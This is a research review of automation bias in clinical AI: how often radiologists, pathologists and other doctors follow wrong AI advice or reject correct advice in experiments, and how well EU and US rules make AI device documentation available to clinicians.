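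Such a duty would be hard to enforce. A radiologist who misses a cancer after the AI reports none might have missed it without the AI, so one case is weak evidence that the AI caused the error. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could, for example, check time stamps to see whether staff approved outputs too quickly. They suggest that technical standards should refer to current research on automation bias. The best standard might require experiments on each oversight arrangement, although they doubt that legislators would accept the cost.

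They also warn that a provider fearing liability for automation bias could overcorrect by designing its tool so that users reject more outputs, including correct ones.

### Dividing the work

Rejecting correct outputs can cost lives. Hildt describes a randomised trial in Copenhagen, where an AI system listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests. The system recognised more cardiac arrests than the dispatchers did, and recognised them faster. Yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more cardiac arrests than those who worked without them. Nobody has established why. The system gave no reasons for its alerts, which may have reduced trust, but it also raised a fairly high number of false alarms, each of which could have sent an ambulance to the wrong patient.

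Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini, in *Calibrating Reliance* (2026), found that under-reliance was the more common failure across six experiments with more than 300 clinicians. The clinicians read knee MRI scans, spinal X-rays, heart tracings or endoscopy images. They recorded a diagnosis, saw advice from a simulated AI that was right about 80% of the time, then gave a final answer.

When the AI disagreed with them, clinicians kept their first answer 72% of the time. The pooled results imply that clinicians whose first answer was right gave it up roughly one time in six when the AI wrongly contradicted them. Clinicians whose first answer was wrong kept it about two-thirds of the time when the AI was right. Average accuracy still rose slightly, by 2 percentage points in the paper's abstract and 3.5 in its pooled analysis.

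Cabitza and colleagues found that reliance was appropriate in only 28% of cases, but their scoring method makes reliance look worse than it was. When the clinician and the AI agreed on the right answer, the case counted as appropriate only if the clinician's confidence then rose. A radiologist who was already certain of the right answer, and remained so, therefore lowered the score.

The design also made under-reliance more likely, because clinicians committed to an answer before they saw the advice. In two of the six experiments the AI was less accurate than the average participant, so ignoring it was often reasonable. The results varied too. The seven specialists who read spinal X-rays accepted correct advice more often than they rejected it.

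Another experiment had a similar result. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging* (2024), Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues had 125 radiologists, other doctors and trainees look for bleeding in 50 head scans, with and without AI. Rejecting correct advice harmed their performance more than accepting wrong advice. This may be partly because correct advice is more common. A tool that is right 80% of the time gives clinicians four times as many chances to reject correct advice as to accept wrong advice, and this ratio rises as tools improve.

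If clinicians add errors in both directions, a tool may do better without them. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) cites studies in which AI alone outperformed people who had access to the same AI on complex medical reasoning tasks. These tasks cover only part of a doctor's work. But if, on one narrow task, AI alone were right in 90 of 100 cases and clinicians with AI were right in 85, five fewer patients would get a correct result with the human check.

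Pranav Rajpurkar, an AI researcher at Harvard, and the cardiologist Eric Topol want to separate the roles. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans*, from the Radiological Society of North America, describes their three models:

- AI goes first, for example by summarising the patient's record, and the radiologist then interprets the scan.
- The radiologist interprets the scan first, and AI drafts the report and suggests follow-up.
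- Software sorts the cases, so that AI handles some alone, radiologists handle others alone, and both work on the rest.

Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that sorting cases was the most promising approach. It is also the riskiest, because an AI system could clear a scan containing a cancer as normal without any radiologist looking at it. The approach depends on knowing in advance which cases the AI handles well. Like the explanation view, it requires reliable information about each case, but software would act on that information instead of a doctor. Rajpurkar and Topol call for pilot programmes and suggest that independent bodies certify AI systems for clinical use.

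Some hospital leaders would go further. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could already replace "a great deal of radiologists". In *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk*, Seth replies that radiologists do more than analyse images and that AI does not yet replicate their judgement. Seth works for a company that sells AI to radiologists, so he has an interest in hospitals keeping them.

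Another option is for AI to look for mistakes in work a clinician has already done. Participants in *Managing risk and resilience in autonomous and intelligent systems* preferred this, and worried about tools that demand constant attention, such as having to cross-check every area an AI marks on a chest X-ray. Clinicians would not have to monitor the AI, but they would still have to decide what to do when its answer differs from theirs, and in Cabitza's experiments they usually kept their own.

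### Where the views part

Much of this dispute turns on questions that experiments can answer:

1. How often do clinicians follow wrong advice when they would have been right without it? If they seldom do, informed clinicians are a reasonable safeguard, and under-reliance deserves more attention.
2. Do clinicians find the instructions and absorb them? The legal arrangement needs them to, while safe design works even if nobody reads the manual.
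3. What can a tool's average performance reveal about one output? The less it reveals, the stronger the case for reasons or warnings attached to each result.
4. Can training and warnings help clinicians reject wrong outputs without also rejecting more correct ones?
5. Do explanations help clinicians spot errors, or do they make wrong outputs more convincing?
6. Do changes in display and workflow prevent more errors than information does?
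7. Do the experimental results hold in working hospitals? Sánchez concludes that existing studies justify monitoring but do not establish how frequent, large or lasting the harm from reliance is in routine practice.

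## How often clinicians follow wrong AI advice

Clinicians do much worse when an AI tool's advice is wrong than when it is right, but this gap overstates the harm from wrong advice, because they would have got some of those cases wrong anyway. In experiments that also recorded clinicians' answers without the advice, they lost between roughly one in six and two in five of their right answers when the advice was wrong.

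### Accuracy with right and wrong advice

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category. Each mammogram came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the correct category 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

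The experiment had no unaided readings for comparison, so these very large falls may partly reflect correct suggestions raising accuracy, not just wrong ones lowering it. If an inexperienced radiologist would have rated 60% of the mammograms correctly alone, for example, then correct suggestions added about 20 points and wrong ones took away about 40. Some of the errors may also have been minor. For instance, BI-RADS category 1 means there is nothing to report and category 2 means a benign finding, so confusing them may not change the patient's care.

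The ten correct suggestions at the start gave the radiologists good reason to trust the system. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a success rate from a short run, puts the system's accuracy at (10 + 1) / (10 + 2), or about 92%. On that evidence, a radiologist who expected to be right 80% of the time alone would have been sensible to follow the system. But it was right only 70% of the time after that, so the experiment partly measured a reasonable response to a misleading sample. Something similar could happen in a hospital if a tool worked well for months and then got worse after the hospital bought a new scanner.

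The high error rate may have made the radiologists more careful, because 12 wrong suggestions in 40 gave them many chances to notice a problem. Even so, most of their ratings were wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a smaller experiment, led by the Milan radiologist Filippo Pesapane, that counted only the cases where readers followed the wrong advice. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms. The researchers had shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. When the radiologists saw the advice before they had decided, they followed the wrong recommendation in 65 of 180 cases (36.1%).

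Wrong advice can mislead doctors whether it is labelled as coming from AI or from a person. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays each, with right advice on six and wrong advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the experiment labelled half of it as coming from an AI system and half as coming from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists did about 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors about 38% better. The label made no significant difference to accuracy in either group. Radiologists rated the advice as worse when they thought it came from AI but relied on it just as much, so doctors' opinions of AI advice are a poor guide to how they will use it.

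Gaube and colleagues also reported how individual doctors did on two cases with wrong advice. Among radiologists, 28% got both diagnoses wrong and another 28% got both right. Among the other doctors, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. Two cases per person are too few to show that some doctors are more gullible than others. By these figures, radiologists were right in about half of the cases with wrong advice. If every radiologist had the same 50% chance on each case, a quarter would get both wrong and a quarter both right, which is close to what happened. None of the personal characteristics that the researchers measured predicted who would get both wrong.

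### How many right answers clinicians give up

A 2023 experiment with knee scans also tested clinicians without AI, which Dratsch and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues did not do. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals looked for torn anterior cruciate ligaments in 200 MRI scans. They read every scan twice, two weeks apart, once alone and once with a working AI system, in random order. Before the clinicians started, the researchers told them how accurate the system was, showed them examples of its mistakes and warned them not to rely on it completely.

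With the AI, average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. Across 8,000 pairs of readings, right advice turned a wrong diagnosis into a right one 833 times, and wrong advice turned a right diagnosis into a wrong one 132 times. Those 132 cases made up 45.5% of the mistakes clinicians made with the AI. The percentage is high partly because clinicians made only 290 mistakes with the AI, compared with about 1,020 without it.

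In the published breakdown, the AI was wrong in about 9% of readings. Clinicians got 77% of these right when they worked alone, but only 67% with the AI. When the AI was right, their accuracy rose from 88% alone to 99% with it. Across all readings, the AI therefore raised their accuracy by about 9 points.

When the AI was wrong, clinicians abandoned 24% of the right answers they had reached alone. Some of those answers would have changed anyway, because people evidently change their minds about hard scans when they read them twice. Where both the AI and the clinicians alone had been wrong, clinicians got the diagnosis right 38% of the time in the round with the AI, despite its advice. The net loss of 10 points allows for such changes, so it is probably the better estimate of the damage.

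Clinicians gave up a similar share of their right answers in other experiments. They gave up about one in six in the six experiments that Cabitza and colleagues pooled, and the general practitioners in Goddard's experiment gave up about a third. In the second half of Pesapane's experiment, radiologists read the mammogram before they saw the advice. They changed a right reading to a wrong one in 33.9% of the cases with an altered recommendation. If about 86% of their first readings were right, as on the unaltered mammograms, they gave up nearly 40% of their right answers.

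Results differed much more between the experiments when the AI's advice was right than when it was wrong. In the knee experiment, clinicians who were wrong without the AI were right 97% of the time when they had correct advice from it. Cabitza's clinicians, who had committed to an answer just before seeing the advice, kept most of their wrong answers even when the AI was right. The knee clinicians had either not seen the scan before or had last seen it two weeks earlier. Their AI was also more accurate, at 91% compared with about 80% in Cabitza's experiment.

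### Partial influence and time pressure

Wrong advice can also do harm when it changes a clinician's answer only partly. In their pathology experiment, Rosbach and colleagues separated automation bias from anchoring, which means giving too much weight to a number one has just seen. They counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of 560 estimates, or about 7%, pathologists showed automation bias by changing a right estimate to a wrong one after seeing the AI's wrong estimate. In another 29, the AI's advice led a pathologist to change a wrong estimate to a right one.

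By that count, the AI did slightly more harm than good. But the pathologists' average error fell with the AI, from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. Both results can be true because an estimate can get much closer to the truth without crossing 25%. The 7% is a share of all estimates, so it is not comparable with the 24% in the knee experiment.

To measure anchoring, Rosbach and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the final estimates. Leaving out its constant term, the result was roughly:

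final estimate = 0.55 × own earlier estimate + 0.44 × AI estimate

Suppose a pathologist correctly estimates 40% and the AI estimates 20%. The model predicts that the pathologist's final estimate will be about 31%. The AI has added nine points of error, but this does not count as automation bias because the final estimate is still above 25%. If the pathologist starts at 30% and the AI estimates 15%, the predicted final estimate is about 23%, so a sample that was good enough for the DNA test now appears not to be.

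Giving the AI nearly half the weight can be reasonable, because averaging your estimate with that of an equally good, independent adviser is usually sensible. It becomes a problem when the adviser is worse than you and you do not reduce its weight enough. The AI in this experiment was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The pathologists gave it less weight when its estimates were poor, but they still moved their own estimates towards the AI's.

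With a ten-second countdown to create time pressure, pathologists gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.48, compared with 0.41 without the countdown. The weight they gave their own earlier estimate was 0.50 with the countdown and 0.57 without it. There were 19 harmful switches in each condition. The average error in those switches was larger under time pressure (27.8 points compared with 19.4), but with so few cases and such a wide spread, that difference could easily be chance. The change in weights is more convincing because it is based on far more data. However, pathologists' time pressure usually comes from the number of cases waiting, which a countdown may not reproduce.

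### Missing what the computer did not mark

Research on omission errors in mammography began before today's AI, with computer-aided detection (CAD), software that marked areas of a mammogram that might be cancer. In the first of two linked studies, reported in *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) showed 20 readers 60 sets of mammograms along with the software's output. Half of the sets contained cancer, and the researchers had chosen them so that the software was wrong about half of the cancers. The results were unexpected, so they showed the same mammograms to 19 other readers without the output. The readers with CAD found significantly fewer cancers, and the difference was greatest for cancers the software had failed to mark correctly. However, the two groups were different people,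 so the readers without CAD may have been better at the task to begin with.

Patient Care, a trade publication, reports a smaller effect from another CAD study. For cancers that the software marked, readers' sensitivity was almost the same with CAD (83.1%) as without it (82.7%). For cancers that it didn't mark, their sensitivity was about seven points lower with CAD (30.1%) than without it (37.4%).

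CAD may have harmed the performance of the best readers most. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed data from 50 professionals who had read 180 mammograms with and without CAD. According to Roy, Rashid and Mia (2026), in *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings*, CAD raised sensitivity by 1.6 percentage points among the readers least able to tell cancer from healthy tissue, and lowered it by 14.5 points among the six who were best at it. Six people are a small group, but the pattern makes sense, because trusting the software cannot make readers miss a difficult cancer that they would have missed anyway.

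Modern AI marks cancers much better than CAD did, but it can still lead readers to miss the ones it leaves unmarked, as in the NHS experiment where the detection rate for unmarked cancers fell from 71% to 39%. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) report in *Automation bias in action* that the ten readers had a median of 14 years' experience and used a commercial system. They read the 60 cases without AI first and with AI six weeks later. Eye-tracking showed that they fixed their gaze slightly less often on cases with an unmarked cancer (0.44 times per second, compared with 0.47). This difference is small compared with the 32-point fall in detection, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

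The AI's false alarms did not mislead the same readers. With the AI, they correctly cleared 39% of the healthy cases it had wrongly marked, compared with 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives the example of a healthy woman's mammogram with three AI marks, which scored 35, 35 and 10 out of 100 for suspicion. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall without AI, but only two did with it, possibly because the low scores reassured them.

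Readers may have become less willing to recall anyone by the second round, which would also explain why they missed more cancers and cleared more healthy women. The design cannot rule this out because everyone read without AI first. Some of the 32-point fall may therefore be unrelated to the missing marks.

### Expertise, difficulty and confidence

Experienced clinicians usually resist wrong advice better than beginners do, but the size of the difference varies widely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans, some of which had false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated the scans with false marks as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI.

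Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, found a similar contrast among 20 radiology residents, who are doctors in specialist training. The residents read text descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Wrong estimates differed from the right ones by 33 to 80 percentage points. Residents in their first three years chose the right next step 45.3% of the time with wrong estimates and 77.3% of the time with right ones. For residents in their fourth and fifth years, the figures were 89.3% and 90.7%.

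The experiments use different measures, so the rows in this table are not comparable with one another, only the two groups within each row.

| Experiment | What the figures show | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues, mammograms | Right category after a wrong suggestion | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Pesapane, mammograms | Followed a wrong recommendation seen before deciding | 41.7% | 30.0% |
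| Knee scans | Right diagnoses lost to wrong advice, per 200 scans | 4.5 | 1.6 |
| Brain scans | Scans with false marks rated unremarkable, without AI and with it | 63% and 23% | 63% and 63% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, text cases | Right next step after a wrong estimate | 45.3% | 89.3% |

Several of these groups were very small. Pesapane's study had two radiologists at each level of experience, and the brain-scan experiment had three. Even so, experienced people consistently relied less on the AI, including in the pathology experiment.

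Residents in their fourth and fifth years seem almost immune to wrong AI advice, while very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time in the mammogram experiment. Differences between the tasks explain this odd result better than differences between the clinicians. The residents read a written description of the findings, so a low risk estimate plainly contradicted a description of an obviously suspicious lump. The radiologists had to judge an image, where neighbouring categories can differ only slightly. Expertise seems to protect clinicians when the case itself contains clear evidence against the advice.

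The chest X-ray experiment supports the same conclusion. Wrong advice misled doctors most in two cases where the problem lay behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, places where doctors are known to overlook disease. A doctor who does not think to check there has no independent reason to doubt the advice. One other case was hard for everyone, even with correct advice, and another was fairly easy even with wrong advice.

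Less experienced clinicians also gain more from correct advice. In the knee experiment, orthopaedic doctors without sports medicine training lost an average of 4.5 correct diagnoses to wrong advice but gained 36.1 from correct advice. The sports medicine experts lost 1.6 and gained 4.4. A hospital that kept the AI from its least experienced staff would therefore cause many more errors than it prevented.

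Confidence is a less reliable guide to how much clinicians rely on AI. Pathologists who were more confident without the AI relied on it slightly less, but those who were more confident with it relied on it more. The second result could mean that confidence makes people careless, or that agreeing with a machine makes them feel confident. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, an experiment with radiology residents, gives some support to the explanation that agreement raises confidence. When residents changed their confidence but not their reading, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement.

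Doctors often have some sense that the advice is wrong. In the chest X-ray experiment, they were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their right ones. The more advanced residents' median confidence was 5 out of 5 for right estimates and 1 for wrong ones, while the junior residents' was 4 and 3. But doubt does not always lead people to reject the advice. The knee system displayed a confidence level with each result, and clinicians did worst when that level was low, despite the warning beforehand. Over part of the low-confidence range, they were less accurate with the AI than without it. When the researchers interviewed 20 of these clinicians afterwards, all denied that the AI had misled them. Clinicians who have never noticed being misled have little reason to think that a warning about automation bias applies to them.

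### What laboratory error rates do to the results

The AI was wrong, or the researchers made its advice wrong, in 25% of the chest X-rays, 30% of Pesapane's mammograms and 47% of the NHS cases. Working tools fail far less often, so the total harm in a clinic would be much smaller. If each wrong output caused the same net loss of 10 points as in the knee experiment, wrong outputs from a tool that errs in 30% of cases would cause three extra errors per 100 patients. At a 1% error rate, they would cause one per 1,000. According to AuntMinnieEurope, Pesapane and colleagues regard their figures as evidence that the bias exists and can be changed, not as an estimate of how common it is in screening.

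Each wrong output may also reduce clinicians' accuracy by a different amount in a clinic than in an experiment. The reduction could be larger because people tend to watch a very reliable tool less closely. It could also be smaller because real systems tend to fail on cases that are hard for people too, whereas researchers can attach a wrong suggestion to an easy case that most clinicians would get right alone. In the knee experiment, where the errors were the system's own, unaided clinicians were right on 77% of the scans the AI got wrong and 88% of the others. They therefore had fewer right answers to lose than if the AI's errors had fallen at random.

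Test sets also contain far more disease than clinicians see in practice. Half of the mammograms in Pesapane's study showed cancer, while screening finds it in roughly 5 or 6 women per 1,000. A clinician who expects cancer in half the cases will probably look carefully at a mammogram the AI hasn't marked. In screening, where nearly every mammogram is normal, clinicians may be more willing to accept the AI's result when it marks nothing, so the fall from 71% to 39% could underestimate the effect in practice as well as overestimate it.

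Taken at face value, that fall would mean relatively few extra missed cancers. Suppose 1,000 women are screened, six have cancer, and the AI leaves one of the six unmarked. If the reader's chance of finding that cancer drops from 71% to 39%, readers would miss about 0.3 more cancers per 1,000 women screened, or roughly one more per 3,000. In the Swedish screening trial, AI support led to the detection of 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, and that figure is already net of any cancers that readers missed because they trusted the AI.

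## Whether clinicians find and absorb the information

The clinicians in the knee experiment received a briefing on the AI system before they read any scans, but hospital staff may not get one. The manufacturer has to write the information down, the hospital has to pass it on, and the clinician has to find it, understand it and act on it when it applies to a patient. If each of these five steps worked 80% of the time, the information would influence only about a third of the decisions it was meant for.

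### What manufacturers make public

Auditors usually study public documents, such as company websites, research papers and regulators' summaries. These show what a doctor could learn about a tool before her hospital bought it. A hospital that buys the tool may receive more information, so auditors cannot tell from public documents exactly what the instructions for use contain.

Clinicians in Europe can often find very little public information about an AI tool. *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, a 2024 audit of 14 radiology products certified for sale in the EU, scored each product's public documentation out of 55 points. The scores ranged from 6.4% to 60.9%, with a median of 29.1%. Doctors could find what data each product needed and what output it produced. But only seven manufacturers summarised their method, five disclosed where their training data came from, and three disclosed when they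 had collected it. No more than two named the equipment used to produce the data, so radiologists could seldom check whether the developers had trained a tool on images from scanners like theirs. The four products without any scientific publications scored lowest, which suggests that doctors depend heavily on published studies for information about these tools.

Manufacturers often have no legal duty to publish more. *The AI cycle of health inequity and digital ageism*, a 2023 article on EU device law, says that only makers of implants and of devices in the highest risk class must publish a summary of safety, performance and clinical evaluation. Most AI tools fall into neither group. The summaries go into Eudamed, the EU's public database of devices, which at the time recorded whether a device was software but not whether it used AI. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* reports that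 Eudamed was still incomplete in 2026 and lacked details of what products do and how manufacturers validated them. The researchers had to rely on vendors and on public sources that might be incomplete or promotional to find out what each tool could do.

The AI Act will give more information to assessors, but not necessarily to doctors. *Will the EU AI Act help to mitigate dataset bias* (2026) explains that providers must describe their training, validation and test data in technical documentation. A notified body, a private organisation that assesses products before sale, checks this documentation and can examine the data where necessary. But a radiologist will see only what the provider also puts in the instructions, and Article 13 requires the instructions to include information about the data only where appropriate. *Challenges and Recommendations in Regulating AI Medical Devices in the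 European Union*, a 2026 review, describes a proposal for device law to specify what users should be told about training and validation data, risks and changes to the algorithm.

More information is public in the United States, because the FDA releases summaries of the devices it authorises, but much is still missing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices authorised up to 2023. Study details were available for 53.3% of them and a sample size for 46.7%. Only 8.7% had an assessment of bias, and 4.5% had information on the demographics of the people studied.

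Reporting has since improved a little. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* found that 15.5% of the summaries for 168 devices authorised in 2024 reported race or ethnicity. Fewer than a fifth of the devices had complete figures for sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people that a tool correctly clears). For most of these devices, a doctor could not calculate from the public summary how likely a flagged patient was to have the disease.

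Some information is missing because nobody has collected it, and better instructions cannot supply it. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* covered every AI device on the FDA's public list up to August 2024. According to RAPS (2025), a body for regulatory professionals, only 505 of them (55.9%) had clinical performance studies available at the time of clearance. By December 2025 the list had grown to 1,357 devices, and researchers had tested three of them on patient outcomes, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026).

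A gap in a public summary does not mean that the FDA overlooked something, because manufacturers submit more than the FDA can publish, partly for reasons of confidentiality (Lui and Wang, 2026, *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*). The audits are therefore good evidence of what outsiders can learn about a device, but weak evidence of how carefully the FDA reviewed it. Lui and Wang also suspect that dense technical summaries look complete to readers even when they omit important facts about fairness, and they want others to test this. They propose that manufacturers name the patient groups they did not study and explain what that means for using the device, both in the public summary and in the current labelling.

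### Short labels in health records

A short label inside the software a doctor already uses should be easier to reach than a manual. The United States adopted this idea for electronic health records, where many risk scores appear. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies record software, and its 2024 HTI-1 rule required developers to provide "source attributes" for decision-support tools. These were the facts a model card would contain, and the California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared them to a nutrition label.

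HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists what developers had to provide by 31 December 2024. The list included:

- who developed and funded the tool
- its intended use, and uses for which it was not suitable
- its output
- descriptions of the training and test data
- whether it used demographic data, social factors or health assessments

Users had to be able to see this information in plain language. The developer could display it directly, put it behind further clicks or link to another page. A sepsis score could therefore meet the rule even if a nurse saw only the score and had to open another page to learn its limits.

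The requirement is about to end, because ONC's new HTI-5 rule, published on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 28 December. According to The Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), the rule removes all the source-attribute requirements and those for managing the risks of predictive tools. The change could affect nearly every American hospital, since 99% reported having certified record software in 2024, as did 91% of physicians. Developers may still provide model cards, but hospitals that want them will have to rely on contracts and market pressure. The National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* adds that developers may still have duties under FDA requirements and anti-discrimination law.

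When ONC proposed the removal, it cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. It is fair to ask for evidence that a mandatory label helps patients, but ONC published its proposal on 29 December 2025, less than a year after the deadline for developers to comply, which left little time to collect any. A label can also help a hospital choose between tools, even if no doctor looks at it during a consultation. The American Hospital Association, whose members buy this software, asked ONC to keep the requirements, according to TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule*.

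Neither the audits nor these accounts of the US rule give a figure for how many clinicians open a manual, a label or a model card. Record software could log how often users open a model card, so this should be easy to measure. The nearest figure is from Carey's *12 key points to remember for AI deployment*, which reports that 29% of medical AI users in Europe, including hospitals and individual clinicians, consider themselves familiar with device law and the rules for monitoring devices after sale. Someone could know those rules without having read a tool's instructions, or vice versa.

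According to Carey's article, a working group of the European Society of Radiology advises providers to supply a tool's baseline accuracy, with its margin of uncertainty, and to show both clearly on the platform that hospitals use to monitor the tool. Clinicians could then compare current results with the original figures without looking for the manual.

People say they want this kind of information. In workshops at Geneva University Hospitals, Bjelogrlic and colleagues asked a mixed panel of health professionals, other staff, patients and students what they needed to know about clinical AI. Of the 29 participants at the first session, 24 had used AI at work and 13 had never heard of AI transparency, but 25 rated transparency important or very important. In a later session, 68% considered documentation of the training data essential, and 84% considered the option to request human review of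 an automated decision essential. However, these were volunteers stating preferences, and a doctor who wants training data documented may be content to let someone else read the documentation.

### Finding the right section

A clinician who opens the instructions has to know where to look. Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in healthcare AI*, tested whether the topics Article 13 requires would help her find the information she needs. They turned those topics into 12 short headings, such as "Intended purpose of the AI system" and "Proper usage". They recruited 812 people in Europe through an online platform: 238 managers, 230 IT workers, 229 patients and 115 health professionals, mostly doctors and nurses.

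Each participant saw two of 24 questions that a user might ask, and chose the heading they thought most likely to lead to the answer. They also rated their confidence in that choice and the question's relevance. Between 63 and 70 people answered each question. There was no answer key, so the study measured whether people agreed on a heading, not whether they chose the right one.

For each of two questions, whether the device was protected against intruders and whether a person oversaw it, 71% of participants agreed on a heading. By the researchers' count, no heading clearly prevailed for 16 of the 24 questions, and fewer than half of the participants chose the most popular heading for 14 of them. Some headings drew more votes than chance would explain on every question, but participants often had several plausible places to look.

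Some of these questions matter directly for safety. Only 44% of participants chose the most popular heading for finding out which patients the device was not recommended for. The answer could reasonably go under intended purpose, risks to health, or performance with specific groups. Only 47% agreed on where to find out whether anyone had tested the device's reliability, and 57% agreed on where to learn which types of patient were under-represented in testing.

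Other questions tested the law less fairly. Article 13 does not require manufacturers to explain whether insurance covers a treatment or who is funding the equipment, so no heading was designed to cover these. Spagnolli and colleagues reply that users expect such information anyway and that manufacturers can add it. That is good advice for designing a manual, but failing to find insurance details has little to do with whether a reader can catch a wrong output.

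Participants tended to be less confident where their choices were more scattered. Average confidence ranged from 2.9 to 4.4 out of 5, and its correlation with agreement was 0.695, where 1 is a perfect correlation. *Transparency in Healthcare AI* (2025), an earlier preprint of the study by Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues, had reported that people felt confident even when their answers scattered widely. Both versions give the same average confidence scores but assign them to different questions, so the preprint probably mismatched them. The corrected result is more encouraging for written instructions, because a reader who knows she may be in the wrong section can keep looking or ask a colleague. The researchers think she may also give up, but they did not test this.

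Difficult words were a smaller problem. When asked to mark any obscure words in the headings, 85% of participants marked two or fewer. More people marked "resilience" (203) than any other word. However, the researchers had already simplified the law's wording, and participants never read the text that would appear under the headings, so the study cannot show whether doctors would understand a full set of instructions. A real document might be easier to use, because readers could search it for a word, or harder, because it would be much longer.

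The results on headings combine all four groups. The 115 health professionals each answered two questions, so only about ten saw any given question. That is too few to tell whether clinicians find information more easily than patients or managers do.

The relevance ratings are uncertain because of the same small numbers, but they suggest that professions differ in what they consider relevant. Health professionals ranked the question about under-represented patients second of 24, while IT workers ranked it 16th. Health professionals ranked the availability of training seventh, while managers and IT workers both ranked it 21st. If a hospital's purchasing or IT department receives the instructions and passes on only what its own staff think is important, clinicians may never see the parts that matter most to them. Spagnolli and colleagues recommend giving each kind of user a different route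 into the document and testing drafts with the people who will use them.

### Whether disclosure changes the decision

Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*, showed doctors the information directly, so they did not have to find it. The researchers asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments, called red and blue, for a 62-year-old man with newly diagnosed multiple myeloma, a cancer of the blood. The study used 12 versions of the patient, which differed in general fitness, kidney disease, lung disease and genetic risk.

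The doctors received information in stages, or tiers:

1. They saw the results of a clinical trial in which patients lived longer without their cancer progressing on red, and learned whether this patient would have qualified for the trial.
2. They saw an AI model's predictions of survival and side effects for this patient.
3. They read whether the model's training data included similar patients, and how well it had performed in an outside test.
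4. In three scenarios, they also learned whether the model had passed a further check, called a replication experiment.

At every tier, the doctors chose a treatment again and rated their confidence. The researchers invented both the trial data and the model's predictions, so no doctor could recognise a real drug or product.

In six scenarios the model predicted no survival benefit from red, contradicting the trial. The table shows how many doctors then changed treatment, before learning anything about the model's training or testing.

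| Scenario | Patient qualified for the trial | Similar patients in training data (revealed later) | Side effects the model predicted | Doctors who changed treatment, out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Yes | Yes | Similar | 21 |
| D | Yes | Yes | Worse with red | 28 |
| G | No | Yes | Similar | 18 |
| H | No | Yes | Worse with red | 23 |
| K | No | No | Similar | 23 |
| L | No | No | Worse with blue | 10 |

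In scenarios C and D, the trial applied to the patient, yet most doctors abandoned the treatment the trial supported because of a model they knew nothing about. This is strong evidence that doctors will act on a prediction without first learning how good the model is. But the experiment did not let them postpone the decision or ask for more information. The screen also labelled the trial results "Population Level" and the predictions "Patient Level", which may have made the model seem more relevant to the man they were treating.

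Scenarios K and L tested how disclosure affected doctors' treatment choices after they had seen the model's predictions. The doctors learned that the model's training data had not included patients like this one. In scenario K, 23 of the 32 doctors had switched to blue, the treatment the model favoured, and only three of the 32 changed treatment after the disclosure. In scenario L, nine changed treatment, and the group ended up evenly split between red and blue.

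The model's predictions may explain the difference. In scenario K, they favored blue on survival and did not count against it on side effects. In scenario L, the predictions on side effects counted against blue, so the choice was closer and a warning could change it more easily. With only two scenarios, this is a guess. The nine changes in scenario L also fell short of the stricter statistical threshold that the researchers set because they were running many tests.

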